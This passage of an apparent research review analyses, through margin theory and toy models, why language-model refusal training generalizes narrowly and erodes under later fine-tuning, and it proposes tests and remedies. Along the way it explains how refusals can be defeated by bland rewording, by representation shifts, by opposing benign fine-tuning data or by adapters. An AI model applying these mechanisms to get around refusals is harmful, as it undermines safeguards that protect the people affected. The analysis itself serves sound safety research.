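When a classifier relies on alarming wording, its weight on that wording raises the margins of typical prompts and lowers those of exceptions, so typical prompts have larger margins. The max-margin solution can have this gap because it maximizes only the smallest margin. Puli and colleagues therefore considered classifiers that give every training example the same margin.

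In the linear model, a weight w on the shortcut creates a gap of 2Bw between the two groups' margins. The gap closes only if w is zero or the noise cancels it exactly on every example. If there are more examples than dimensions, the noise weights would have to satisfy more equations than there are unknowns, and with probability 1 they cannot. The only classifier with equal margins is then the one that uses only the stable feature.

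To push training in this direction, they used losses that start rising again once the margin passes a threshold. One adds a multiple of the squared score to the logistic loss. Another follows the logistic loss up to the threshold and then mirrors it. On the simulated data, these losses brought test accuracy to 100% within 5,000 epochs.

The experiment closest to refusal uses CivilComments, a dataset of online comments that a model must label toxic or non-toxic. Mentions of particular demographic groups act as the shortcut. When subgroup labels were used to choose the settings, accuracy in the worst of 16 subgroups was 60.1% with standard training and 67.8–69.9% with the four modified losses. Without those labels, it was 60.7% and 65.6–67.8%. Each figure averages only two runs. The margin explanation predicts these gains, but a loss that discourages large scores also changes how much and for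 how long each example influences training, so the gains don't show that margin maximization caused the original errors.

This result also doesn't directly apply to refusal training, which usually involves far more weights than examples. A model can then use noise to equalize the margins as easily as to memorize exceptions, so equal margins no longer guarantee that it relies on the stable feature. Puli and colleagues acknowledge this. Their image and comment models all had far more weights than examples, and they suggest that a penalty on weight size helped select a better solution among those with equal margins.

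### Two ways to bring a shortcut back

Without noise, the shortcut has no advantage. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) gives an example with four distinct points, (±1, ±B), in which the first coordinate is the stable feature and the second is the shortcut. With weights w₁ and w₂, typical examples have margin w₁ + Bw₂ and exceptions have margin w₁ − Bw₂. Any weight on the shortcut, positive or negative, lowers one of these margins and increases the norm of the weights. The max-margin solution therefore has w₂ = 0, whether exceptions make up 40% of the data or 0.1%.

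So margin maximization doesn't lead to shortcuts in general. Nagarajan and colleagues identify two conditions, which they call geometric skew and statistical skew, under which a linear classifier comes to rely on a shortcut even though the stable feature is fully predictive.

Geometric skew arises because real examples differ in how clearly they show the stable feature. In the paper's experiments on handwritten digits and small photographs, the weights needed to separate the classes by stable features alone grew with the number of examples, probably because larger samples contain more borderline cases. Exceptions to the shortcut are few, so separating them takes little weight. Using the shortcut for typical examples and adding just enough of the stable feature to get the exceptions right can therefore take less weight than relying on the stable feature alone.

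Suppose a classifier scores prompts on two coordinates, harmfulness and alarming wording, and refuses when the score is positive. The typical harmful prompt closest to the boundary is at (1, 1), and the closest exception, a harmful request in bland words, is at (3, −1). Harmless prompts are the mirror images. Weights (1, 0) use harmfulness alone and have a squared norm of 1. Weights (0.5, 0.5) give both harmful prompts a margin of 1 with a squared norm of only 0.5, and they are the max-margin solution. They give a new harmful request in bland words at (0.8, −1) a score of −0.1, so the classifier complies. With weights (1, 0), it would have refused.

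The paper also bounds the weight on the shortcut. Let r be the size of the stable weights that the exceptions need by themselves, divided by the size that the whole dataset needs. With B = 1, the shortcut's weight is at least 1 − 2√r and at most 1/r − 1. Reversing the shortcut changes an example's margin by twice this weight, so an example with a margin of 1 crosses the boundary if the weight exceeds 0.5. The lower bound guarantees this crossing only when r is below 1/16. As r approaches 1, the upper bound falls to zero.

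Puli and colleagues object that a classifier can put some weight on the shortcut without making errors, and they give an example of one that does so and still gets every test exception right. The objection seems fair for moderate skews, but a severe skew can still cause errors. How often refusal data are severely skewed is an empirical question.

Statistical skew has nothing to do with the max-margin limit. It comes from stopping before the limit. Return to the four points with B = 1, let a fraction p of the examples be typical, and train from zero with the exponential loss and infinitely small steps. At the start every example pulls equally hard, so the majority pushes weight onto the shortcut. This weight then settles at

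½ ln(p/(1 − p))

while the weight on the stable feature keeps growing like ln t. With p = 0.9 the shortcut weight approaches 1.10. Its ratio to the stable weight is about 0.17 at time 1,000 and 0.08 at time 1,000,000. A blandly worded request with a tenth of the usual harmfulness would be on the wrong side at the earlier time and on the right side at the later one. Nagarajan and colleagues prove similar bounds for a broader class of datasets without geometric skew. The ratio falls as 1/ln t, and the bounds are larger when the shortcut matches the label more often. With no correlation between shortcut and label, they are zero.

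To separate the two effects in neural networks, the paper made two copies of each image in a set, one with a shortcut that matched the label and one with a shortcut that contradicted it. This dataset has neither kind of skew. A second version duplicated the matching images until they outnumbered the others 10 to 1. Duplication cannot change the max-margin solution, because it adds no new constraint. Yet networks trained on the second version were more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut, on both handwritten digits and small color photographs. So a trained network's reliance on a shortcut is not, by itself, evidence that margin maximization caused it.

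### A wide margin with a nearby boundary

In the graph-paper example, the normalized margin was also the distance from the boundary to the nearest prompt, so the max-margin solution was the hardest to defeat with a small change to a prompt. In a deeper network, the normalized margin no longer equals this distance, because the distance also depends on how quickly the score can change as the input changes.

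*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) gives an example of how this happens. The training set has d points, half positive and half negative, each on its own axis at distance √d from the origin. If d = 10,000, each point is 100 units from the origin. We can compare two networks that each have one hidden ReLU unit per training point.

In the first network, each unit has a negative bias that keeps it silent unless the input is close to its own training example. The score has the correct sign and a magnitude of 1 on every training example. The input must move 50 units to change the sign.

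The second network has no biases, and its first-layer weights are half as large. It gives exactly the same scores on the training data with smaller weights, so it has the larger normalized margin. But without biases, at each training example, the units for all the other examples are right at their thresholds. From a positive example, a small step, of length about 2.8, towards all the negative examples at once activates 5,000 negative units. Each lowers the score by only 0.0004, but together they lower it by 2, from +1 to −1.

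The biases in the first network protect it, but they also add to the size of the weights, so a preference for small weights disfavors them.

The paper's general theorem concerns two-layer ReLU networks trained on nearly perpendicular examples, all of length √d. Robust networks exist for such data, meaning that it takes a perturbation of order √d to change the sign of their score. But for every network that satisfies the KKT conditions for the max-margin problem, as Lyu and Li's limiting networks do, a perturbation of order √(d/m) is enough, where m is the number of examples and the classes are reasonably balanced. The same vector, added or subtracted according to the label, works for every training example. Because this vector depends only on the data, it also works on every other network that satisfies the conditions, whatever its width or starting point.

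The proof covers only a limited number of training examples, roughly √d if they are random. In experiments with up to d^1.5 examples, Vardi and colleagues found that one small perturbation still flipped the predicted labels of all the examples on the margin, which were at least 92% of the total. Changing the network's width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. They trained until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, raising the step size along the way, so these networks were much closer to convergence than a fine-tuned chat model would be.

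That work covers only training examples. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends it to new examples drawn from k clusters. The cluster centers are nearly perpendicular and have length √d, and each cluster belongs to one of two classes. The clusters could stand for kinds of request, such as weapons, fraud, recipes and homework, though this is again an inference. If the training set is large enough to cover all the clusters, networks that satisfy the KKT conditions classify new examples almost perfectly. But a perturbation of order √(d/k) flips the classification of nearly all of them, while robust networks withstand perturbations of order √d. With d = 10,000 and k = 100, and ignoring constants, the first perturbation has size 10 and the second has size 100.

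The reason is similar to the one in the earlier example. A robust network can devote a unit to each cluster, so that only one unit matters near any input. Training instead moves toward networks that are sensitive to all k cluster directions at once, so many small changes to an input add up. The same bias can therefore produce both good accuracy on new requests and poor resistance to small shifts. The contrast is especially clear for the tightest clusters in the paper, where copying the label of the nearest training example would be both accurate and robust.

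### Changing the network or the labels

These proofs apply to particular networks, and Min and Vidal (2024) show in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* that the results depend heavily on the activation function. They replaced the ReLU with a version that raises its output to a power p, rescaled so that the network remains homogeneous. For inputs of length 1, this multiplies the usual ReLU output by the cosine of the angle between the input and the unit's weights, raised to the power p − 1, so a unit responds weakly to inputs that only roughly match its weights.

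Suppose one class has 25 perpendicular clusters. A unit that points in their average direction has a cosine of 0.2 with each center. With a ReLU, its responses to the 25 centers add up to 5, while a unit that points at one center responds only to that center, for a total of 1. With p = 3, each response is cubed, so the averaging unit's total falls to 25 × 0.008, or 0.2, which is less than the specialized unit's total of 1.

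For cluster centers of length 1, a classifier built from the class averages fails under perturbations slightly larger than 1/√K, where K is the total number of clusters. If the clusters are tight enough, a classifier with one unit per cluster can withstand perturbations up to about 0.71 for any K. Min and Vidal prove this for classifiers they constructed by hand. They conjecture that training from very small initial weights leads to the averaging classifier with ReLU units, and to the one-unit-per-cluster classifier when p is at least 3 and not too large. A partial analysis of early training and simulations with ten clusters support this conjecture. Raising p also made networks more robust at telling odd from even handwritten digits and at sorting features from a pretrained image model into ten broad classes.

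*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) later proved the ReLU half of the conjecture for similar data. The proof follows gradient descent for a finite time and doesn't rely on the max-margin limit. This kind of brittleness can therefore appear long before training nears that limit, which makes it more relevant to practice, but the cause may then be how units form early in training rather than margin maximization. The proof also needs small random initial weights, while safety fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model.

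Li and colleagues removed the problem by training a network to identify the individual cluster instead of just the class, and then using its output to decide the class. The resulting classifier had the best possible order of robustness. Training with these finer labels also improved robustness in experiments on handwritten digits and small photographs.

A network can remain brittle even when the limit of training is robust, because training may approach that limit very slowly. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) study a network with two ReLU units and two training points, at −1 and 1. The limiting boundary is at 0, as far as possible from both points. Once each unit responds to only one of the points, the boundary's position after t steps is roughly c/ln t, where the starting weights set the constant c. If c is 1, the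 boundary is still about 0.14 from the center after 1,000 steps and about 0.07 after a million. They prove that convergence is never faster than this rate, apart from exceptional starting points. This is the small-shift counterpart of statistical skew, since the limit is robust but training doesn't reach it.

### Predictions for refusal

None of these papers studies refusal, so every prediction here is an inference. The shortcut results are relevant to two groups of prompts that go against the usual pattern: harmful requests in bland words and harmless ones in alarming words. If margin maximization has led a model to memorize these exceptions, it should have clearly positive margins on the ones in its training set and low or negative margins on new ones. Changing a training exception's incidental details but not its meaning should also reduce its margin sharply, much more than similar rewording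 would for a typical prompt.

Low margins on new exceptions could equally come from statistical skew. Changes to the training set can help to tell the two apart.

| Change to refusal training | If the max-margin limit is responsible | If unfinished training is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate typical prompts | No change | More reliance on the shortcut |
| Duplicate exceptions | No change | Less reliance |
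| Add new and varied exceptions | Less reliance | Less reliance |
| Train far longer | Reliance persists | Reliance slowly declines |

The duplication tests are the most useful because duplicating examples does not change the max-margin solution. However, they require long training runs, since the prediction of no change applies in the limit of training. A loss that discourages very large refusal margins should also reduce reliance on alarming words if the argument about equal margins holds for models with more weights than examples.

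The natural place to look for small shifts is in the model's internal representations. Rewording a prompt may change its representation only slightly, even though the two wordings are not close as inputs by the straight-line distance these theorems use. If refusal resembles the networks of Frei and colleagues, shifting the representation in one direction should turn refusals into compliance for many unrelated kinds of harm. The same direction should work on other models fine-tuned on the same data from the same starting point, as long as their representations have stayed comparable.

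The theory also predicts that training on four times as many kinds of request should halve the shift needed to defeat refusal, if the kinds are nearly perpendicular in the model's representation and the balance between harmful and harmless kinds stays the same. This is surprising because training on more kinds of harm also improves coverage, which would normally seem to make a model safer. The result on finer labels suggests also testing a remedy, which is to train models to name the category of harm before refusing. These models should withstand larger shifts than models trained on the same prompts with a single stock refusal.

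## The margin explanation of why later training undoes refusal

The explanations so far concern a single training run, but refusal erodes during a second run, on later data. Taken literally, the max-margin theorem predicts that the second run eventually erases the effect of the first. As a linear classifier trains indefinitely on the later data, their contribution to its weights grows without limit, while the contribution from safety training stays finite. The direction of the weights therefore converges to the max-margin solution for the later data alone, regardless of the starting point.

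But this growth is logarithmic and fine-tuning is short, so we can infer little from the limit about how much refusal remains after a later stage of ordinary length. To predict that, we need results that track the weights from one task to the next.

### The smallest move that fits the new task

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data*, study a linear classifier that learns several two-class tasks in turn, without access to the earlier data. On each task it minimizes the exponential loss plus a penalty for moving away from its previous weights,

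(λ/2) × (distance from the previous weights)²

They then let λ shrink towards zero. With a penalty this weak, the classifier always fits the new task, and the penalty only affects which of the many possible solutions the classifier reaches.

Raising an example's margin m keeps lowering its loss, e^(−m), but once that loss is about as small as λ, the gain no longer outweighs the penalty for moving further. Margins on the closest examples therefore end up near ln(1/λ). Dividing all the weights by ln(1/λ) turns this into a margin of 1, and learning a task then amounts to solving

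minimize ‖w − w_old‖² subject to a margin of at least 1 on every example of the new task

This procedure is sequential max-margin. Each task has a region of weight space in which all its margins are at least 1, and learning the task moves the weights to the nearest point of that region. Weights already inside the region stay where they are. If the weights start at zero, the first task gives the ordinary max-margin solution.

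Evron and colleagues prove that for almost all separable datasets, the direction of the regularized weights converges to the direction that sequential max-margin gives. Convergence is slow, as in the original theorem, because the main term grows like ln(1/λ) and the error grows like ln ln(1/λ) for each task learned. At λ = 10⁻⁶, these are 13.8 and 2.6.

They define the forgetting of an earlier task as

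the largest value of (max{0, 1 − margin})² over its examples

Forgetting is zero just after the classifier has learned the task, and a value below 1 means that it still gets every example right. The bound on forgetting assumes that some single set of weights solves all the tasks. Let w* be the smallest weights that give every example of every task a margin of at least 1, and let R be the length of the longest example. Then forgetting is at most

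‖w*‖² R²

The largest normalized margin that any classifier can have on all the tasks together is 1/‖w*‖, so the bound allows more forgetting when the tasks are hard to fit with a single classifier. The bound is never below 1, so it can't by itself guarantee that the classifier still gets the earlier examples right.

### One refusal and one later answer

Let r be a harmful prompt that the model learns to refuse, and let b be an example from later training. Both are vectors of length 1 with their labels already multiplied in, and c is the cosine of the angle between them. The smallest weights that give r a margin of 1 are r itself. Under these weights b has a margin of c, and the shortest way to raise this to 1 is to move a distance of 1 − c along b:

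w = r + (1 − c) b

The score of r under the new weights is the refusal margin,

1 + c(1 − c) = 1 + c − c²

Suppose b is the question about killing someone in a video game, and the later training data include an answer to it. Multiplying a harmless prompt's features by its label reverses their direction, so if the features have a cosine of 0.8 with those of the harmful prompt, c is −0.8. A question about baking bread might have a c near 0, and another refused prompt on a similar subject would have a positive c.

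Fine-tuning often has no explicit penalty on distance, but this example works without one. When each task has one example, Evron and colleagues show that plain gradient descent with infinitely small steps reaches the same weights, up to scale, if it stops every task at the same loss. With several examples per task, the two procedures can give different results, but in the case they plot the weights pointed in similar directions, at 166.8 degrees with early stopping and 163.1 degrees with weak regularization.

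We can therefore read the result as a probability. Suppose both stages stop at a score of 4.6. At that score, a model that can only refuse or comply gives the right answer 99% of the time.

| Cosine c | Refusal margin after the later stage | Probability of refusing (99% before) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 99.7% |
| 0 | 1 | 99% |
| −0.3 | 0.61 | 94% |
| −0.6 | 0.04 | 55% |
| −0.8 | −0.44 | 12% |

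Refusal flips when c falls below −0.618. The refusal margin shrinks faster as conflict grows because the later example starts with a lower margin, so the weights have to move further, and more of that movement points against r.

At c = −0.8 the two examples are still compatible, because the weights 5(r + b) give both a margin of 1. The squared length of these weights is 10. Forgetting is 1.44², or about 2.1, which is within the bound of 10. The later stage brings the weights closer to the set of joint solutions, from a distance of 3 to 2.4. Evron and colleagues prove that this distance never increases in sequential max-margin, but the refusal can still flip.

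Weak conflicts can also add up. Suppose ten later examples are at right angles to one another, and each has a cosine of −0.1 with the refusal example. Training on any one alone would lower the refusal margin from 1 to 0.89. Training on all ten would lower it by 10 × 0.11, to −0.1. A dataset of thousands of ordinary questions could therefore undo refusal even if none resembled a harmful one, as long as the small effects mostly lowered the margin.

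The example is unrealistic because the safety-trained model starts out refusing the harmless question. If the model already answered it with a margin of 1, sequential max-margin would not change its weights. Real fine-tuning would usually still change them, because it trains the model to produce a particular text as well as to comply.

The effect on refusal also depends on how far each stage trains. If the later stage continues until its margin is p times the margin safety training reached, the refusal margin ends at 1 + pc − c² times its original value. It becomes negative when c is below −0.41 for p = 2, but only when c is below −0.78 for p = 0.5. Evron and colleagues find the same effect when the penalty weakens from task to task. If each λ is the square of the previous one, the old weights count for half as much when the classifier learns the next task.

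### Longer sequences and stronger penalties

A long sequence of tasks can cause more forgetting than any single task in it. In one construction by Evron and colleagues, each task is a single example of length 1, pointing almost horizontally with the same slight upward tilt. Weights that point straight up solve every task. But when neighboring tasks differ only slightly, the learned weights turn with the examples instead, and the worst forgetting appears to approach ‖w*‖²R² as the number of tasks grows, though no single update would look dangerous. For refusal, the analogue would be a model that many users fine-tune one after another, each on data much like the last.

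Repeating the same tasks in a cycle or in random order prevents this, because the weights converge to a joint solution and the forgetting bound shrinks exponentially with the number of stages. For our pair at c = −0.8, each cycle multiplies the shortfall in the refusal margin by c², or 0.64. After each of the first five cycles, the refusal margin is −0.44, 0.08, 0.41, 0.62 and 0.76.

Random task order helps limit forgetting even if no task repeats. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) prove in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* that after k tasks in random order, with or without repeats, average forgetting is at most 7‖w*‖²R²/k^(1/4) in expectation. Unlike the earlier exponential bound for random order, this one does not weaken as the number of distinct tasks grows. But it falls below ‖w*‖²R² only after 2,401 tasks, and when a developer trains a model once for safety and then for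 a customer's purposes, the tasks are neither randomly ordered nor repeated.

A stronger penalty on movement is another possible defense. *Continual Classification Beyond the Kernel Regime* (Karpel, Evron and colleagues, 2026) keeps the penalty strength λ finite and chooses the value that gives the lowest loss on new examples after T tasks. This value grows roughly as T/log T. Every task in the paper's setting supplies fresh, noisy examples of the same rule, so the penalty mainly averages out noise. Refusing harmful requests and answering similar-looking harmless ones also follows a single rule in principle, but each stage of fine-tuning shows only part of that rule, and the paper's model does not account for this.

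Some methods penalize movement only in directions that mattered for earlier examples. In our pair, such a method would not penalize movement perpendicular to r, so the weights would go straight to 5(r + b) and the refusal margin would stay at 1. Evron and colleagues show that weighting the penalty by Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the old predictions are to each direction, prevents forgetting in linear regression but not always in classification. It fails, for instance, when two perpendicular earlier examples already span the whole plane, because every direction then matters equally. A language model has far more directions than safety examples, so the conflict is much easier to avoid.

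### Returning to refusal in small doses

Sequential max-margin trains every task to completion. Jung, Cho and Yun (2025), in *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification*, instead run a fixed number of gradient steps on each task, with the logistic loss and no penalty, and then switch to the next. If the tasks are jointly separable and recur in a cycle, the weights behave like

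w = ŵ log t + a bounded remainder

where t counts stages and ŵ is the max-margin solution for all the tasks together. So the classifier reaches the same limit as if it had trained on all the data at once, although it never sees more than one task at a time. The same holds in random order, with probability 1.

This happens because each example keeps contributing to the gradient, by an amount that depends on its current margin. If training on one task lowers the margins of another task's examples, those examples contribute larger gradients when training returns to them. With small steps, the updates over a cycle add up to roughly one large gradient step on the combined data. Jung and colleagues use this to show that the joint loss falls from one cycle to the next, though it can still rise within a cycle.

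Repeated sequential max-margin lacks this guarantee. In the paper's three-dimensional example, task 1 consists of (1, 1, 0) and (1, −2, 1), and task 2 of (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, −2), where each point is already multiplied by its label. The joint max-margin direction is (1, 0, 0), with a normalized margin of 1. Sequential max-margin converges to (12/11, 1/11, 1/11), which classifies all four points correctly but has a normalized margin of about 0.91.

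Jung and colleagues measure forgetting as the rise in a task's loss between the end of its own stage and the end of the cycle, averaged over tasks. After J cycles it is at most

step size × steps per stage × L(J)² × (opposition between tasks)/(number of tasks)

where L(J) shrinks like ln²J/J. Opposition is the sum of the sizes of all negative dot products between examples of different tasks. If there are none, later tasks never raise the loss on earlier ones. To illustrate this, they divided the same six examples into two tasks in two ways. When opposing examples were in different tasks, forgetting was positive and faded to zero. When the division made the tasks agree better, each task lowered the other's loss instead, and this benefit also faded to zero.

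The theorem requires very small steps. For our pair at c = −0.8, the step size times the number of steps per stage must be below about 0.042, so no stage can move the weights further than that. A single later stage that takes the video-game question to 99% after safety training moves them by about 8.3, roughly 200 times as far. The theorem therefore covers frequent switching between small amounts of refusal training and other training, but not one long stage followed by another.

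Their experiments go somewhat further, training a network with 500 ReLU units on three tasks in turn, in repeated cycles. Each stage lasted 3,000 steps, which was enough to fit the first task completely. Forgetting was large in the first few cycles and then fell close to zero, and the decision boundary became almost identical to that of a network trained on all three tasks at once. The results were similar when each stage used newly sampled examples of its task.

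### What replay should do

Replay mixes examples of the earlier task into the later training. If the later stage in our example includes r as well as b, sequential max-margin has to keep both margins at 1 or more. For any negative c above −1, the weights move to (r + b)/(1 + c), and the refusal margin stays at exactly 1. But at c = −0.8 the weights have to move a distance of 3, compared with 1.8 without replay, and the normalized margin of the refusal falls from 1 to 0.32, which is the most that any classifier can achieve on both examples at once.

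As with duplicated prompts, the share of refusals in the mixture doesn't matter in the limit of long training. Over a practical length of training it does. Suppose that a fraction q of the later training data is r and the rest is b. The max-margin solution gives the two equal coefficients, so late in training they must add to the weights at equal rates:

q e^(−margin of r) = (1 − q) e^(−margin of b)

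The refusal margin therefore trails the other margin by ln((1 − q)/q), which is 2.2 when refusals make up 10% of the data and 4.6 when they make up 1%. This gap stays constant while both margins grow, so even a small share of refusals would eventually be enough. But at the margins where fine-tuning stops, a gap of 4.6 could leave the model complying.

There is evidence that replay reduces forgetting in language models, although not specifically forgetting of refusal. In a small sequential experiment, *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) eliminated forgetting by adding text the model itself had generated. In more realistic settings, training the model to match its earlier output probabilities on replayed text led to the least forgetting. The amount of forgetting also depended on model capacity, dataset size and learning rates. These experiments don't establish that the max-margin limit explains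 why replay helps, since keeping old examples in the loss would help under almost any theory of training.

The protection may also be limited to the replayed prompts. If a model can satisfy the constraint on a replayed prompt by memorizing that prompt's incidental details, as in the shortcut model of Puli and colleagues, its margins on other harmful prompts can still fall. *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) analyzes networks that are trained with all earlier data retained and can learn either a signal or the noise in individual examples. It finds that task order still matters, because learning tasks with a stronger signal first makes the weaker ones easier to learn and can help prevent forgetting.

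### When the two stages contradict each other

Someone might fine-tune a model to answer the same prompts that safety training taught it to refuse. In our pair, this is the case c = −1. No weights can satisfy both examples, and a single later stage of training lowers the refusal margin from 1 to −1.

Jung and colleagues also cover tasks that are separable individually but not together. They assume that the examples span the whole space and that every direction misclassifies at least one example. The joint logistic loss then has a single minimum at finite weights, and repeated cycles through the tasks converge to it. If the step size is set smaller when more cycles are planned, the squared distance from the minimum after J cycles is roughly proportional to 1/J².

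For refusal, cycling through the two datasets would therefore lead to a compromise between their labels, as with the disputed prompt in Ji and Telgarsky's setting. A single later stage does not converge to such a compromise, because its data does not include the refusals.

They tested convergence on a linear classifier that distinguishes photographs of airplanes from those of cars, with the images split into three tasks. After 1,350 cycles, the weights were close to those from joint training, even with a larger step size than the theorem allows.

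Exact contradictions are probably rare in benign fine-tuning. Even malicious data usually contain prompts that are not in the safety set, and a model with billions of weights can often fit both sets. The data from the two stages are then technically separable, but the refusals that survive may be little more than memorized exceptions.

### Unrelated tasks and LoRA

*A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (Xu, Min and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the opposite extreme, in which the later task has nothing in common with the earlier one. The model is a linear classifier whose original weights have size ρ and point in the max-margin direction for the old data. A LoRA adapter BA then learns new data, with a penalty on the size of A and B. In the simplest version of the theory, each new example is perpendicular to all the old examples and to all the other new ones.

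If the penalty is too strong, the best adapter is zero. Below a threshold, the adapter becomes nonzero, and when the new data contain all the original classes, it points in the max-margin direction for the new data. Weakening the penalty further makes it larger. Let Θ be its size. Because the old weights and the adapter are perpendicular, the size of the combined weights follows from Pythagoras's theorem:

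√(Θ² + ρ²)

Xu and colleagues define forgetting as the fall in the normalized margin on the old data, which makes it

Forget = γ_pre × (1 − ρ/√(Θ² + ρ²))

where γ_pre is the normalized margin before the adapter. An adapter half as large as the old weights costs 10.6% of that margin, and one of equal size costs 29.3%.

But the adapter gives every old example a score of exactly zero, so each one keeps the same total score and the same probability of refusal. Only the normalized margin falls, because its denominator has grown. Likewise, in the two-vector example at c = 0, the refusal margin stays at 1 while the length of the weights grows from 1 to √2, so the normalized margin falls by 29.3%, from 1 to 1/√2. This formula therefore can't explain why a fine-tuned model starts complying with harmful prompts that it used to refuse.

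The margin explanation could account for why prompts the model still refuses become easier to reword so that the model complies. In a linear classifier, the normalized margin is the distance from an input to the decision boundary. An adapter as large as the old weights can therefore leave a refusal unchanged but make the smallest shift that overturns it 29.3% shorter. The added vulnerability lies in the directions the adapter responds to, so an attacker would exploit it by making a harmful request look more like the new task.

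The size of this effect in a chat model depends on what counts as the old weights. If ρ is the size of all the pretrained weights, an adapter is usually tiny by comparison, and one that is 1% as large reduces the normalized margin by only 0.005%. If ρ is the size of the part that safety training added, a later adapter could easily be as large. The theory doesn't determine which ρ to use, because its old weights contain only the solution to the old task.

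Xu and colleagues present their result as a reason why LoRA forgets little. They assume that the adapter's rank is at least the number of classes in the new data, but beyond that, forgetting depends on the adapter's size rather than its rank. Researchers dispute whether LoRA has an implicit bias that matters here, but a full update of the same size, also perpendicular to the old data, would cause the same loss of margin.

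The theory also covers merging several adapters into one model. When the tasks are perpendicular, merging never flips an old answer, but each adapter increases the size of the weights. Three adapters, each as large as the old weights, would halve the normalized margin. Xu and colleagues used the theory to choose how strongly to weight each adapter, and compared this rule with five other methods on six image and text benchmarks. Models merged with the rule kept an average of 93.32% of the accuracy of separately fine-tuned models, compared with 92.87–93.15% for the other methods. These small differences offer little support for the theory, and none of the tasks involved refusal.

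Xu and colleagues acknowledge that perpendicular tasks are a strong assumption, and they also prove versions of their result for nearly perpendicular data. But small overlaps can add up when there are many later examples, as the ten weak conflicts above show. For neural networks, *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) identifies conditions under which unregularized gradient descent forgets arbitrarily little, so forgetting can be low without LoRA or an explicit penalty.

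### Predictions about erosion and replay

To apply these results to a chat model, we have to treat its scores as linear in the weights near the starting point, as Sasaki and Sato do for DPO. Each example's vector is then the gradient of its margin, so a researcher can measure the angle between the refusal gradients and those of the later data before training on that data. Benign datasets should erode refusal most when their gradients oppose the refusal gradients, and answers to harmless questions that sound alarming are likely examples. Data with gradients perpendicular to the refusal gradients should leave refusals intact, and data that include refusals of similar requests should strengthen them.

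This prediction is a weak test of the margin explanation, because any small gradient step changes the refusal margin in proportion to the same cosine, whether or not training approaches a max-margin solution. A more distinctive prediction is that an example's influence should fall exponentially as its margin grows. Among later training examples at the same angle to refusal, those the model initially gets wrong should therefore cause most of the erosion, and removing those it already gets right by a wide margin should hardly reduce it.

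The size of the later update relative to the safety update should matter too. Margins grow like the logarithm of training time, so doubling the length of safety training would add only about 0.7 to the refusal margin and give little protection. Continuing the later training to a higher margin should flip refusals at milder angles. Where the data are close to perpendicular, a larger update should leave the refusal rate on the original prompts unchanged, but a smaller change to those prompts should be enough to defeat the refusals. A test that counts refusals only on unmodified prompts would miss this.

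Replaying refusal examples during later training should keep refusal margins positive on the replayed prompts and close relatives, even at angles where a single later stage without replay makes them negative. The benefit should depend on the logarithm of the share of refusals in the data, so raising that share from 1% to 10% should help about as much as raising it from 0.1% to 1%. A separate safety stage afterwards should work less well than replay. In the example with c = −0.8, it would restore the refusal margin to 1 but lower the later example's margin to −0.15, so the model would again refuse the question about the video game.

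## The view that short training from a pretrained model decides the outcome

The margin explanation bases its account of refusal on the weights that gradient descent would approach if it ran forever. Developers stop safety fine-tuning after a few hundred or a few thousand steps, and a rival view holds that this is too early for the limit to matter much. On this view, the features that pretraining left in the network and the training recipe (the optimizer, learning rate, batch size and stopping point) together decide which prompts the model refuses. Refusal would be narrow because training reused existing features, and later training would erode it when the recipe moved the weights too far.

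### What a few thousand steps can achieve

One pass through 100,000 preference pairs, roughly the size of the Index run, takes about 3,000 steps in batches of 32. For gradient descent on a linear classifier, the error in direction shrinks as 1/ln t, and ln 3,000 is about 8. Halving the remaining error would take 3,000² steps, or 9 million, and reducing it to a tenth would take 3,000¹⁰ steps, or about 6 × 10³⁴.

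The initial error depends on the starting point. Suppose that a model's scores are linear in its weights near the pretrained values, and that two harmful prompts have perpendicular feature vectors of length 1. Before safety training, their refusal margins are −2 and −10. Training raises both to about 5, where the model refuses 99.3% of the time. The update has raised one margin by 7 and the other by 15, so it is 20 degrees away from the max-margin direction, which would raise them equally. For the two increases to come within 10% of each other, both margins would have to reach 78. Under gradient descent that takes more than 10³¹ times as long, because margins grow like the logarithm of training time. When training stops in practice, the update largely reflects how far the pretrained model was from refusing each prompt.

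This estimate assumes separable data, fixed features, the logistic loss, a constant step size and, most importantly, plain gradient descent. Developers usually fine-tune chat models with AdamW, and margins can grow much faster under Adam-type optimizers. Most schedules also decay the learning rate to zero, which has an effect similar to shortening the run. The margin is a better measure of how far training has gone than the number of steps, since larger gradients or learning rates produce the same progress in fewer steps. A model that gets an example right with probability 0.99 has a margin of 4.6 however many steps it took.

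Stopping early can also leave a classifier relying on a shortcut that it would stop using if training continued toward the max-margin limit. Nagarajan and colleagues described this effect as statistical skew.

### Features that pretraining makes cheap

In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) work out exactly how the starting point affects the solution in a diagonal linear network. In this model, the coefficient on each input coordinate is the product of a first-layer weight and a second-layer weight, with a separate pair of weights for negative coefficients. They pretrain the network on one task, keep the first layer, reset the second layer to a chosen size, and fine-tune on another task until the error is zero. They use squared error, so the weights settle at finite values, and the starting point can permanently affect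 the solution.

Many sets of coefficients fit the fine-tuning data, and training selects the one with the smallest total penalty. For a small coefficient z, the penalty is about z²/(2s), where s increases with the size of the pretrained coefficient. For a large z, it grows only slightly faster than |z|. Reusing a feature therefore adds a smaller penalty if pretraining used that feature heavily.

The initial weights determine which part of this penalty matters. In a lazy regime, the network keeps its features nearly fixed and reweights them. In a rich regime, it changes its features and favors solutions that use few of them. To see what this could mean for refusal, suppose that harmfulness and alarming wording always occur together in the training data, with wording twice as large, and that pretraining used harmfulness eight times as strongly as wording. Minimizing each penalty subject to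 fitting the data gives these results:

| Regime | Training minimizes the sum of | Share of the refusal score due to harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent of pretraining | absolute coefficients | 0% |
| Lazy, independent of pretraining | squared coefficients | 20% |
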